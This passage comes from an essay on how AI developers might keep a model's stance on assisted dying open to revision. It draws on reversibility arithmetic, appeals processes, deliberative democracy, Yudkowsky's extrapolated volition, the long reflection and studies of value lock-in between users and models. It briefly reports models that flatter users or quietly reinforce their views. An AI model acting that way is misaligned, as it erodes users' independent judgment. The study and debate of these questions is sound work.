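Suppose *c* is 1. If switching is free, the left side is *q* × 0.4 × 10, so reviewers need more than a 25% chance of learning the truth. If switching costs 6, a correction is worth only 4, and they need more than a 62.5% chance. The table shows how these thresholds change with the switching cost and the developer's confidence in A.

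| Switching cost | Chance reviewers need if the developer is 60% sure of A | Chance reviewers need if the developer is 80% sure of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 25% | above 50% |
| 3 | above 36% | above 71% |
| 6 | above 62.5% | staying open never pays |
| 8 | staying open never pays | staying open never pays |

A choice that is hard to switch away from is, on a small scale, irreversible in practice. At 60% confidence, if the loss from switching is 7.5 or more, keeping the choice open would bring no net benefit, even if the reviewers were certain to learn the truth. So a developer that calls its stance revisable but encourages hospices to build years of paperwork around it reduces the value of its own promise.

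Confidence is hard to rely on here because developers judge their own. A developer that is 90% sure of A will conclude that staying open is never worthwhile, even when switching is free and even if its confidence is badly misplaced. But that result assumes a mistake would last only one year after the review. If the stance would stay in force for ten years, switching is free, and *c* is still 1 and counted only once, this developer should stay open whenever the reviewers have a better than 10% chance of learning the truth.

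The example depends on an agreed standard of being right. Arrow and Fisher's planner can wait and see how much people come to value the wilderness. Nothing quite like that will happen with assisted dying. Reviewers might learn how often doctors misjudge a prognosis, or how many disabled patients felt pressed to agree, and these facts would change some minds. But two people who accept all the same facts can still disagree about whether anyone may end their own life, and then nobody can say what it would mean for the reviewers to have learned the truth. The developer could define the right stance as whatever a fair panel would endorse after long reflection. That would give *q* a meaning again but also bring back the regress.

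The example also assumes that reviewers who reach a verdict are always right. If they are right only 80% of the time, following them raises the chance of a right stance from 60% to 80%, instead of to 100%. This halves the gain and, if switching is free, doubles the threshold from 25% to 50%. Reviewers whose own views the model has shaped might be right even less often.

Even an agreed standard may go out of date. Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that any fixed statement of values will, because AI systems change the world it was written for. Suppose a developer trains a model to act only with a user's consent, defined as explicit approval. Once the user trusts the model as a companion, they may approve things they would otherwise have refused, and the definition can't distinguish this approval from free agreement. Spizzirri concludes that a specification becomes a trap at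 "closure", when it stops changing in response to the process it governs.

If this is right, a developer may need to revise even a stance that was correct at first. The two-year example leaves out this possibility. But the argument is philosophical, and Spizzirri applies it mainly to autonomous systems. A fixed specification is often good enough for a narrow tool under outside supervision, such as one that only finds free hospice beds.

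A more modest case for reversibility doesn't require the two sides to agree on what is right. Before a developer has chosen a stance, each side can apply the formula using its own view of the right answer and its own estimate of the chance that the developer will get it wrong. Both may well find that reversibility is worth its drawbacks. Their agreement might not last once the developer has chosen, because the side that gets its way has less reason to want a review. The terms for revising the choice should therefore be settled before anyone knows which side will need them.

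### A route, a reviewer and a date

A developer can easily declare a rule open to revision, but the declaration means little unless people can challenge the rule, somebody has the power to change it, and that person must decide by a set date.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) describes what a genuine second look would require. One example is the woman whose father has motor neurone disease, and who got an answer from a model that didn't include the disability objection. She would need to know that she could challenge the answer, and be able to do so without much effort or expert help. A private company could hear the challenge first, in a unit separate from the team that made the rule, but she should then be able to take it to an outside ombudsman, tribunal or regulator. The company must not choose which cases the outside reviewer may hear, and the reviewer needs guaranteed access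 to the records, including material about the model itself where the case depends on it. Abiri also wants short published deadlines, and says a company's silence should not count as a refusal.

Companies can build an appeals process that changes very little. Abiri warns of such theatrical appeals, and notes that even prominent oversight bodies for social media platforms have depended on the firms that authorised them, which limited their independence and access to data. These bodies did make the platforms more transparent. But a developer that gives a reviewer its powers can also take them away.

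Winning an appeal might also get the woman a better answer while leaving the rule in place for everyone else. Mayer (2025), in *Infrastructuring Contestability*, proposes a system in which people can contest the rules themselves. Communities would write machine-readable "value profiles", and users would choose which to switch on. A group that lost an argument inside its community could copy the profile, amend it and use its own version, which programmers call forking. Fixed rules about human rights, existing law and the prevention of harm would apply to every profile.

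Forking suits people who can choose their own settings, but a hospital ward needs one rule for everybody on it. Mayer also suggests requiring a police force to publish its priorities, such as how much weight it gives violent crime relative to minor offences, so that outsiders can test predictive software against them before the force buys it. This approach would be more useful on a ward. A hospital could publish how its model should present end-of-life options, and although patients could not change the settings, they and their advocates would have a written rule to challenge. Mayer's whole scheme is untested, and Mayer acknowledges that large, well-funded communities could overwhelm small ones without special protection for minorities.

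Abiri would connect individual appeals to the rules more directly. Anyone could petition for an amendment, and the rule-makers would have to reply. They would also keep a public register of appeals, outcomes and the rule changes that followed. If the register listed 400 challenges over three years to a developer's rule on assisted dying, and no changes, the rule might be excellent or the procedure might be a sham. Readers could look at the developer's replies to judge which.

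Abiri also recommends scheduled amendment cycles, which set a date for reconsidering a rule. A sunset clause is stronger because it ends the rule on a set day unless someone renews it, so the people who want to keep the rule have to make the case for it. Such a clause is much less effective when the body that issued the rule also decides whether to renew it, as with the US budget office's memo on buying AI.

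### When a choice should be hard to undo

Constitutions deliberately make some rules hard to change, which lawyers call entrenchment. Andrae cites North Carolina's constitution of 1776, under which the bill of rights "ought never to be violated on any pretense whatsoever". Two-thirds majorities in both chambers can amend most of Germany's Basic Law, but its "eternity clause" bars amendments to its principles of human dignity and democracy, however large the majority. These clauses look like a mistake if reversible choices wrong people less.

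The democratic argument for reversibility has little to offer a minority that will never win. Supporters of assisted dying lost narrowly in 2026 and can reasonably hope to do better, but people with a rare disability cannot expect to outvote anyone, so the promise of another vote is worth nothing to them. Vobruba notes that by democratic standards nobody would accept a majority's decision about whether a minority may use its own language. The chance that a later majority might reverse the decision would hardly help. So a developer could reasonably entrench a rule that its model must never tell disabled patients that their lives are not worth living.

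Zippelius offers a way to decide what else should be made permanent. Majority rule rests on the idea that each person's conscience counts as much as anyone else's, so a majority can't legitimately abolish that equality or anyone's continuing right to take part. Popper gives a similar reason for making the rule of law permanent. Zippelius's argument doesn't support entrenching a verdict on assisted dying, which he lists among the questions people would disagree on even if they all followed their consciences.

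Basic protections are hard to separate from disputed verdicts, though. Both camps on assisted dying appeal to dignity, and whoever interprets an entrenched word can change what it requires without altering the text. If a clause protects a right but not itself, a majority can also repeal the clause and then the right. Most German lawyers think that the eternity clause protects itself as well. A company can much more easily break a promise never to change a rule, unless a court or regulator can enforce the promise.

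Revising a rule also makes things harder for people who have adapted to it. A patient might draft an advance directive with a model's help, then get advice from the next version that casts doubt on the choices in it. Abiri points out that people can't learn to live under rules that keep changing, and recommends stable categories, advance notice of important changes and a log that explains them. Every review also gives well-funded campaigners another chance to get their way. These are good reasons to hold reviews at fixed intervals, with an exception for serious new evidence, but they don't support making a rule permanent, since most people can cope with a rule that changes every three years.

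However, a patient with six months to live gets nothing from a review in three years. Adding up the gains from keeping a choice open can hide this, because the total combines gains to different people. In the two-year example, patients in the first year get the same stance they would have had if the developer had locked it in, and only patients in the second year benefit from a correction. If the stance was wrong, the first year's patients have as strong a complaint as if the developer had never planned a review.

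The case for reversibility doesn't justify withholding every stance until reviewers are sure. Suppose the developer waits for the review and gives no useful answer in the first year, so that year is worth 0. Even if the reviewers are certain to learn the truth, the expected value over the two years is only 10, compared with 12 from locking in A at once. Acting on A while keeping it open to revision does better than either when reviewers are likely enough to learn the truth and the loss from switching is small enough. Waiting makes more sense when acting would make the choice impossible to undo. For example, a model could reasonably suggest that a patient talk to a second doctor before an irreversible decision, as long as the patient has time.

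People should therefore be able to correct an individual answer without waiting for the rule to change. The daughter needs the missing objection within days, while her father can still consider it, but the argument over how the model should answer everyone else may go on for years.

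## Does keeping later deliberation open favour some values over others?

Scheduled reviews are of little use if nobody has an objection to raise. Suppose the developer asks a panel every three years whether its model should keep giving draft C. By the third review, all the members have learned about assisted dying mainly from the model. The developer can still change its rule just as easily, but the panel can no longer think of a reason to. Keeping deliberation open means preserving people's ability to argue about a question, as well as somebody's power to act on the argument.

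Some people think the question of assisted dying should be closed, and they too have a stake in the dispute. Keeping deliberation open can still seem less partisan than any verdict, since supporters and opponents can both keep arguing.

### Decisions that bind people for now

Deliberative democracy is the view that people who impose laws on one another owe one another reasons that each could accept. In *What Deliberative Democracy Means* (2004), Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, political theorists who helped develop the view, argue that a decision reached this way should bind everyone for a time but remain open to later challenge. Their first reason is that human understanding is imperfect, so a decision that looks sound today may look worse once new evidence appears. Their second is that most political decisions leave some people on the losing side, who will accept the result more readily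 if they have a chance of changing it. The second reason is close to Vobruba's hypothesis about outvoted minorities, but the first applies even when everybody agreed.

Their main example is health care in Oregon. In the early 1990s a state commission ranked several hundred conditions and treatments to decide which ones a public programme for poor people would fund. It relied mainly on costs and benefits, and it placed capping a tooth well above removing an appendix. After a public outcry, the commission held community meetings and revised the list. When legislators saw which treatments the budget would still exclude, they found more money. The commission had treated the budget as fixed, but the discussion led people to question it. The case shows that reopening a decision can add options that nobody was considering. A single favourable case can't show that deliberation usually improves decisions,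 and the outcry might have produced the money without any meetings.

Some provisional decisions can be more doubtful than others. Gutmann and Thompson think nobody has to reargue slavery every generation, because its abolition has withstood challenge and there is no reason to think it would fail to do so now. They also wrote, in an openDemocracy article on medical ethics, that a bioethics committee's conclusions should always be open to challenge in a later forum. A developer could therefore train its model to condemn slavery flatly and still treat assisted dying as an open question.

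Gutmann and Thompson (2002) apply the same idea to their own theory. In *Pourquoi la démocratie délibérative est-elle différente ?*, they call the principles that guide deliberation "morally and politically provisional". People can challenge the voting rule, the agenda and even the demand for mutually acceptable reasons. A developer that followed this view would let people contest how it chooses its review panel, as well as the answer the panel approves.

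### Letting humanity's future judgment decide

The best-known attempt to build this kind of openness into an AI is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), a proposal for what a superintelligent AI should do if its programmers knew how to give it any goal they liked. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, thought that giving the AI a short list of moral principles would be a disaster, because the programmers might choose the wrong ones and humanity would be stuck with them. He proposed that the AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and had matured together, and then act where those wishes agree.

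If Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, his decision is for A but his "volition" is for B, because he would choose B if he knew the facts. Moral questions need a much longer extrapolation, and Yudkowsky named three ways it could go wrong. *Spread* means that a person's future wishes are unpredictable, *muddle* that they contradict each other, and *distance* that the person today would struggle to understand them. Agreement depends on the strength and clarity of wishes as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The AI should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

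An AI guided by people's extrapolated wishes might find that those wishes converge on one answer about assisted dying, or that they still conflict. If humanity's future choice is unpredictable, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to leave the options open and wait for people to decide.

The plan was meant only as a starting point that humanity's extrapolated wishes could replace entirely, which led Yudkowsky to doubt some of his own safeguards. Two days after finishing the essay, he added that demanding broad agreement for every change could make it too hard to escape the programmers' first design. He also rejected an AI that served each person's volition separately, because no collective decision could then undo a mistake in how the programmers had divided people up. Developers who require near-unanimity before revising a rule face a similar problem, because that requirement protects whatever they chose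 first.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", and that the programmers' definition of volition could have enormous effects. He later restated the plan in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, where he recommends it only to people who are extremely confident they can align a very advanced AI with a complicated target.

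Keeping deliberation open is also different from predicting how it will end. If an AI forecasts that people will come to accept assisted dying and acts on the forecast, they may never have the argument that was supposed to persuade them. OpenAI's rule against treating a user's predicted decision as already made guards against this on a small scale. Yudkowsky similarly held that someone helping a friend should stop extrapolating the friend's wishes at the point where the friend would no longer readily agree, though he thought a superintelligence needed different precautions. The rule for friends is the better guide for today's models because they often misjudge people.

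### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill proposed that people do the reflecting themselves, in a "long reflection". Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then spend a long period working out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible on a large scale, such as settling other star systems. MacAskill suggested in 2018 that this might take a million years, and Ord suggested in 2020 that it might take centuries or more.

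MacAskill has since made the idea more general. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he uses "viatopia" for a state that puts society in a good position to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that would look like. The long reflection is now one proposal for such a state. He compares society to travellers lost in the wilderness who don't know which way to go but know they should climb to higher ground. His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes keeping many futures possible, helping better arguments win over time, and having enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

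The last item is in some tension with the first. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, MacAskill answered that the American Constitution locked in "a method that doesn't involve lock-in itself". It fixed a procedure for debating and changing most other things, whereas a constitution that gave one family absolute power would have fixed far more.

He is now quite doubtful that reflection would lead people to agree, because some will not want to reflect, some will start from bad intuitions, and others will accept an argument without acting on it. He has more hope for compromise between people who still disagree. This weakens one reason for waiting, since a long debate about assisted dying, for example, might leave people as divided as before. The remaining reason is that waiting would at least give people who still disagree a chance to hear each other and find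 terms they could live with.

*The Long (Self-)Correction* is even more pessimistic. It argues that humans are too bad at philosophy and long-range strategy, and too unaware of this, to be ready for very powerful technology. On this view, more time to think would help only if people also corrected the flaws in their thinking, which they might fail to do.

### The regress returns

All these proposals rest on two commitments, and someone can reject either. One is fallibilism, the belief that even our most confident moral views might be wrong. The other is that people should settle how they live together by giving each other reasons as free and equal people, which Gutmann and Thompson acknowledge is broadly a liberal idea.

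A believer who holds that God has forbidden the taking of innocent life, and that the matter is therefore settled, will think that merely treating the question as open denies something true. Gutmann and Thompson would let the believer take part, but they rule out appeals that rest only on the authority of revelation, because other citizens can't assess them. The believer may argue that legalisation would put pressure on frail patients, but the reason that matters most to them doesn't count as a justification.

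MacAskill mentions religious and ideological believers who would refuse to reflect because they might lose their faith. A fallibilist will see this as fear of finding out the truth. The believer may see it as sensible, like avoiding bars after promising to stay sober. We can't say which of them is right without deciding whether a change of mind after long reflection would be learning or corruption, and that is part of what they disagree about.

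Yudkowsky argued that people who think they already possess the true morality lose nothing from extrapolation, because it will find any chain of moral reasoning that would convince every human who heard it with an open mind. This argument assumes that reasoning can reach the true morality, so it fails for someone who thinks that God's commands bind people whether or not reflection would lead them there.

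In *Deliberate and Free*, the political theorist Lucas Swaine argues that liberals can accommodate more of these people if they stop demanding personal autonomy and properly respect heteronomy, a less demanding standard that doesn't expect people to examine their lives critically. That would help a devout family live by its own rules, but a legislature or a developer would still have to decide whether the rule for everyone else should stay open.

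Objections to keeping deliberation open can also be secular. Suppose a country allows assisted dying, 500 people a year die that way, and the next review of the law is three years away. Someone who regards the practice as murder expects 1,500 killings before the review. In a country that prohibits it, a supporter expects three more years of patients dying in agony that legalisation would have spared them. Neither can see the delay as neutral, because some rule is always in force while people deliberate.

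Gutmann and Thompson can reply that their principles are provisional too, so the believer may argue for replacing them. But the believer would have to do so by deliberating under the principles in dispute, which is circular in the same way as a majority vote on whether majorities should decide. In Patten's terms, keeping deliberation open can be neutral downstream, between people who already accept that they might be wrong or that they owe each other reasons, but not between them and people who accept neither.

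### Hanson's objection to waiting

Keeping a question open can also greatly burden people who have no settled answer to protect. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, the economist Hanson (2021) argued that ordinary life constantly produces changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. These changes come from many small choices that happen to push in the same direction, and they can transform a society within a few decades. Preventing them for centuries would take far more control than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and Hanson thinks the body in charge would deserve to be called a "world government".

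He adds that the waiting itself would change people. Generations who grew up in a static world of moral debate might come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever, which would close most of the options it was meant to keep open.

EA Forum's *Long reflection* reports the related objection that humanity can't put off all decisions about global governance or enhancing the human mind until the reflection, because it would have to make some of them to get there. Creating a world authority strong enough to keep everyone safe during the reflection would itself be a large and possibly permanent choice about how to live.

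Supporters can reply that the reflection need only block changes that nobody could ever undo, such as extinction, while allowing many that would merely be hard to reverse. This would make it much less restrictive. But it would also allow what Andrae calls practical irreversibility, which is how a choice about AI would most likely become permanent. Supporters can also say that the alternatives are worse, since competition between companies and states will otherwise settle humanity's future without anyone choosing it. That may be true, but it is a clearer reason to slow down a few dangerous decisions than to wait for centuries. MacAskill's move from the long reflection to viatopia is a partial concession, because a society can put itself in a good position without standing still.

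It is also unclear who could authorise such a pause. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, objects that MacAskill and the movement around him have claimed the authority to legislate for humanity without anyone's consent. The same objection applies to a developer that declares a moral question still open on behalf of all its users.

Hanson's objection is much weaker against that developer than against a plan for all of civilisation, because keeping a chatbot from campaigning on assisted dying doesn't require a world government. But his point about vetoes still applies on a small scale. If the developer promises to keep draft C until all its advisers agree on something better, one adviser can keep it in place indefinitely. Deliberation needs a rule for reaching decisions as well as one for reopening them, and Gutmann and Thompson accept that it will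 usually have to end in a vote.

### What opponents of openness keep

The best reply to the charge of bias is that keeping the question open, though it reflects values, leaves people who dislike that choice a way to reverse it. The believer can still argue that the question should be closed, and may persuade the developer to train its model to oppose assisted dying. If the developer permanently closes the question in favour of legalisation, the believer has no such chance, and neither does a supporter of legalisation if the developer closes it the other way.

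One of Yudkowsky's thought experiments gives even a committed partisan a reason to keep later deliberation open. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who are careful enough to fear making a mistake, and who ask what advice they would give an atheist building the same AI. Telling the atheist to follow the Qur'an would be pointless, so they have to offer advice the atheist might accept, such as not trusting one's present opinions and taking everyone in the world into account. The programmers then see that they should follow this advice themselves. In the same way, a campaigner who wants to close the question of assisted dying can ask what they would want from a developer on the other side.

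The thought experiment gives people a reason to accept the exchange if they doubt their own wisdom or think their opponents may hold power. Someone who is certain and already in charge has no reason to accept it. That person could still owe others a justification, but the argument for that rests on equality, not on the thought experiment.

The reply also runs into difficulty if the believer wins the argument and asks the developer to make the new stance permanent. If the developer agrees, open deliberation will have been used to end open deliberation, and the next generation loses its protection. If the developer refuses, the believer was free to argue for closing the question but could never have got it closed. Popper chose refusal when he denied that any majority may abolish the rule of law, and MacAskill's arrangements that nobody can easily overturn also tend towards refusal.

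The second course is easier to defend because it denies the believer only a guarantee that no one will ever reopen the question. The believer can still get the model to oppose assisted dying, and keep it that way for as long as their side keeps winning the argument. A permanent stance in favour of legalisation would rule that out too. The difference is large for most partisans, but it is smaller for someone whose faith requires that the question never come up again, and nobody can fully answer that person's complaint.

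The asymmetry therefore supports ranking a choice that keeps debate open above one that forecloses it, but only for the complaint of having been shut out of the argument. It doesn't make the interim rule fair. A patient who dies in pain under a prohibition, or someone who regards the lethal prescription their mother accepted as murder, may gain nothing from the law remaining open to debate. Open debate also does little for a small minority with no realistic chance of winning it.

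### Who gets into the argument

Leaving a question open to later deliberation leaves it open only to those who can take part. Gutmann and Thompson hold that how democratic a deliberation is depends mainly on whom it includes. Athens had a deliberating assembly but excluded its many slaves from it. In Oregon, the poor people who would lose treatment were missing from the discussion, an absence Gutmann and Thompson call a glaring defect. They also note the objection that informal ideas about what counts as a proper argument can exclude people even when no rule does.

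Yudkowsky wanted to begin with all living humans and let their extrapolated wishes decide whether to add others, such as chimpanzees. That is a reasonable start, but those left out at first have no say in whether they are added later. He also worried about giving too much weight to those already present. Someone might check the AI's plan before it took effect, but a checker from the America of 1800 might have vetoed the America of 2000 because of interracial marriage. MacAskill lists who should have power as one of the main unsettled questions about a viatopia, and asks about future generations and AIs as well as people from every society.

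Some people affected by a rule on assisted dying can't take part in reviewing it. Most patients the current rule affects will be dead before the next review, so each panel hears from a new group of patients and from the relatives of the last one. People with advanced dementia can't speak for their present selves. The panel could reserve places for hospice patients, disabled people and the recently bereaved, and take evidence at patients' bedsides. These choices would affect the outcome, and whoever makes them exercises the same kind of power as the developer who first chose the raters.

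### When the participants all ask the same AI

Even an inclusive panel may fail to deliberate independently if its members get their information and arguments from the model under review. MacAskill thinks people come to reflect well on their values mostly through dealing with other people, and worries that even AI systems that avoid the worst flattery may subtly reinforce their users' existing political and ethical views. He would prefer a model that helps people examine their values to one that gives them what they want in the moment, though he thinks it would be a mistake for the model to promote a particular moral theory.

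*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examined a feedback loop between people and AI models. People's opinions shape a model through its training data, the model's answers shape people's opinions, and developers then train the next version on those opinions. The researchers suspected that this loop could make a population settle on false beliefs and lose alternative views.

Their mathematical model has one AI and many users (*N* in total), who all try to estimate an unknown number. In every round, each user gets a new piece of noisy evidence. The AI combines the users' current beliefs and announces the result, and each user merges the announcement with their own evidence. Users mistakenly treat the AI as an independent source, although its announcement already contains their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice and become overconfident. The AI then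 combines these overconfident beliefs into its next announcement, which increases the users' confidence further.

Write *λ*₁ for the weight the AI gives each user's belief and *λ*₂ for the weight each user gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. Qiu and colleagues proved that the group has no chance of settling on the true value if

(*N* − 1) × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂ > 1

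The left side is the factor by which an old belief's influence grows on each trip from the users to the AI and back. If there are 100 users, the AI gives each user a weight of 0.1, and each user gives the AI a weight of 0.2, the factor is 100 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2. The influence then doubles on every trip, and after ten trips the group counts its early evidence about a thousand times. New evidence arrives at a steady rate, so it soon has almost no effect. If the factor is below 1, the influence of old beliefs fades and the group finds the truth.

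Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, because with 100 users both weights need only exceed 0.1. It is more demanding for a widely used model. If the AI simply averages its users, each gets a weight of 1/(*N* − 1) and the condition becomes *λ*₂ > 1, which means people would have to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. The researchers similarly note in a footnote that people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group grows. The theorem also doesn't establish how wrong the group will be. The users' errors are random and independent, so a large group might freeze quite close to the truth. A shared blind spot, such as never having heard the disability objection, would be more dangerous because it wouldn't average out.

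The researchers then simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had a small language model play 100 people with different opinions on four topics, including population decline and the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg. The opinions came from a debating forum on Reddit. The model also played an authority that the others believed to be an expert, although the authority drew its views from theirs. On all four topics, opinions bunched together over the rounds, usually near one end of the scale. The group started split on Ginsburg but was almost unanimous after 200 rounds.

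This simulation makes the mechanism easier to picture but is weak evidence about people. The same model played the simulated people and the authority, which alone could have made their views converge. The simulated people were also told how far to trust the authority, and they received no new evidence that might have changed their minds. Qiu and colleagues say they want more realistic simulations that include such evidence.

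Their real-world data came from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with older versions of ChatGPT over about a year. The researchers extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured variety by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were in the tree. They focused on concepts about morality, politics or religion. If the loop worked as they suspected, the variety of these concepts should shrink over time, and faster after each switch to a version trained on newer human data.

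The results were mixed. Variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5-turbo. At all three switches in the data, the trend on the main measure turned downwards. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for user identity, all six measures pointed towards less variety after a switch, but only two of the effects were statistically significant, neither of them on the main measure. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early and partial, and say they are not certain why the drops occurred.

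One less worrying explanation is that a new version may be better at certain tasks, so people bring it more of those and fewer of everything else. The data also record only what people typed, which can become less varied while their beliefs stay the same. The study therefore gives a reason to watch for lock-in, but it doesn't show that any belief has become locked in. Aldahoul and colleagues found that ordinary conversations with a model did not detectably change people's views, which is some reassurance, though only about policy questions.

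Even a mild version of the loop would matter to a developer that reviews its rule on assisted dying. Suppose 55% of its raters prefer answers that lean towards legalisation, so the next model leans that way, and two years later the figure is 60%. The developer might take the increase as new support for its stance when the model itself caused part of it. This lowers *q*, the chance that reviewers learn whether the stance is right, in the earlier calculation of what an open choice is worth. Qiu and colleagues point out that current training methods treat human feedback as something the AI can't influence.

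Developers can ask raters and panel members to write down their views and reasons before they see any of the model's answers. They can recruit some people who rarely use AI, and hear directly from hospice staff and disabled campaigners instead of relying on a model's summary of their views. They could also randomly give some users a model that raises neglected objections, and check months later whether those users know more of the arguments on each side. Qiu and colleagues think AI companies are well placed to run such experiments because they have the users and long records that outside researchers lack. The companies would do well to start soon, while many people still hold opinions on assisted dying that they formed without asking a chatbot.

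## What follows when these grounds conflict?

If a developer tried to offer disclosure, a changeable default, exit and open revision together, some of them would conflict.

### Where one protection weakens another

Exit works best when many models take different stances, but people can revise a stance together most easily when they all use the same model. If ten companies' models answer questions about assisted dying, a disability group that persuades one company to change its rule must still persuade the other nine. Users who dislike the change can also switch to a model from a company that hasn't made it.

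Rival models might drift further apart. In an experiment with 1,884 Americans, reported in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026), Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid them for accurate answers. If each company then trains its model on feedback from its own users, the models could come to differ more, which would sort the users more sharply. To test part of this, the researchers trained two copies of each of several models on simulated feedback, one from an audience that was 90% Democratic and the other from an audience that was 90% Republican. On new survey questions that sharply divide the parties, the two copies chose different answers between 12% and 41% of the time, depending on the model.

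In a further trial, which used a very small model and a single run, the copies disagreed on 31.9% of questions when each learned only from its own audience, but on 3.8% when both learned from the whole population. Pooling feedback this way would give people a common stance to argue about, but anyone who objected to it would have no model with a different stance to switch to. Because the study used simulated users and an extreme split, it shows how models could drift apart but does not measure whether they are doing so. Törnberg and colleagues doubt that rival companies would pool feedback voluntarily, and point out that somebody would still have to decide whose preferences define the shared target.

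Personal settings can weaken shared debate. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, objects that companies train models for an average user who may not exist. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, everybody gets direct answers. Gârbacea thinks personalisation would help the 40% without making the others worse off. That is plausible for the length or formality of an answer, but settings that cover assisted dying can leave other people worse off. Supporters and opponents whose models agree with them will hear less of the other side. They also have less reason to take part when the developer reviews the default, because they have already changed their own settings.

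Gârbacea accepts that personalisation risks filter bubbles and value lock-in, and proposes "bounded personalization", in which universal safety rules stay fixed and users can adjust the rest. Those rules would protect a suicidal user, but they would do little for public debate unless they also required the model to mention the other side's main arguments, even for users who would rather turn this off.

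The conflict is hardest to avoid with open-weight models, which appeal to a hospital because it can control its own copy. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, studied a large Reddit forum for people who run such models themselves and found that members valued this control. One complained that a company's unannounced updates had broken their workflow. But this control also means that the developer can't take back a bad model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that OpenAI could withdraw an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, but has no way to recall gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month.

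A developer can publish a corrected version but, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, can't guarantee that people will adopt it. A public review could therefore change the rule without changing the copies already in use. Casper and colleagues suggest staged release, in which a developer gives limited access and watches for unexpected uses before deciding whether to publish the weights. This puts a review before the irreversible step but won't catch a fault that takes years to show. Members of the forum were largely untroubled by irreversible release, and some observed that it makes laws against AI harder to enforce. People who want public bodies to be able to revise a model's stance will see that as a serious drawback.

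### Five designs compared

This example uses five invented designs for a model that answers questions about assisted dying. The letters that label them are unrelated to those of the draft answers that the 100 raters ranked. All five designs first give a new user the same two-sided answer, and they differ only in the arrangements around it.

| Design | Disclosure | Default users can change | Exit | Scheduled public revision |
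|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: hidden and fixed | no | no | no | no |
| B: disclosed and fixed | yes | no | no | no |
| C: disclosed and user-changeable | yes | yes | no | no |
| D: rival models, none disclosed | no | no | yes | no |
| E: disclosed and publicly reviewed | yes | no | no | yes |

A design wrongs people less than another if it has all of the other's protections and at least one more. Design A has no protections, so it is the worst. Designs C and E both have B's disclosure and another protection, so each is better than B.

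The rule decides six of the ten possible pairs. It cannot rank D against B, C or E, because of these four designs D is the only one that offers exit and the only one without disclosure. It also cannot rank C against E, because of the two only C has a changeable default and only E has a public review. The result is a partial ordering, a ranking in which some pairs of options cannot be compared.

The economist Amartya Sen thinks that good reasoning can properly end without finding a best option. *Reason and Justice* distinguishes an optimal option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal one, which is not worse than any other. Designs C, D and E are maximal but not optimal. A developer that has to build something may find this frustrating, but the ordering still gives it some guidance, since it can't defend keeping design B if it could add a setting or a public review at reasonable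 cost.

Yes-or-no scores are crude, and D's "yes" for exit is the most doubtful. Exit helps people only if they know how the alternatives differ, and in design D nobody has told them. A strict scorer would therefore rank D equal to A. If the rivals all published their leanings, perhaps in the "political nutrition label" that Fisher and colleagues propose, the design would offer both disclosure and exit, and would rank above B.

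### A published comparison with the same gaps

Fisher and colleagues rated their eight techniques for approximating neutrality on five characteristics: utility (giving helpful information), safety (avoiding harm), clarity (being easy to interpret), fairness (treating all viewpoints impartially) and user agency (leaving control with the user). Several techniques got identical ratings, so the table groups them.

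| Technique | Does well on | Does badly on |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform neutrality (consistent answers for everyone) | utility, safety, clarity, fairness | user agency |
| Refusal | safety, clarity, fairness | utility, user agency |
| Avoidance (a related reply that doesn't answer) | utility, safety, fairness | clarity, user agency |
| Reasonable pluralism (all reasonable views); neutrality through diversity | utility, fairness, user agency | safety, clarity |
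| Output transparency; system transparency; reflective neutrality | utility, clarity, user agency | safety, fairness |

No technique does well on everything, and none combines safety with user agency. Uniform neutrality beats both refusal and avoidance because it has all their strengths and one more. Those are the only clear wins among the 28 possible pairs; four pairs are ties, and the other 22 can't be compared.

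Counting strengths would rank uniform neutrality first, with four against three for each of the others. But counting this way gives the five characteristics equal weight, which someone who cares most about users' control would reject. Fisher and colleagues suggest matching the technique to the question rather than naming an overall winner. They propose doing this either with a fixed decision tree, which outsiders can inspect but which handles subtle cases badly, or by combining many people's judgments, which is more flexible but can favour the majority.

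### Three ways to rank the rest

A developer could rank the grounds strictly, using each one only to break ties left by those above it. If the order is disclosure, public revision, changeable default and then exit, the designs rank E, C, B, D, A. A fair argument for putting disclosure first is that people can't make good use of a setting, a rival model or a review if they don't know what they might object to. But this also suggests that much of disclosure's value lies in what it helps people do next. Under strict priority, design B, which tells users about a stance but gives them no way to act on it, beats design D however good D's alternatives are. Finer scores would make the result even stranger, because a slightly clearer policy document would outweigh the loss of every rival supplier.

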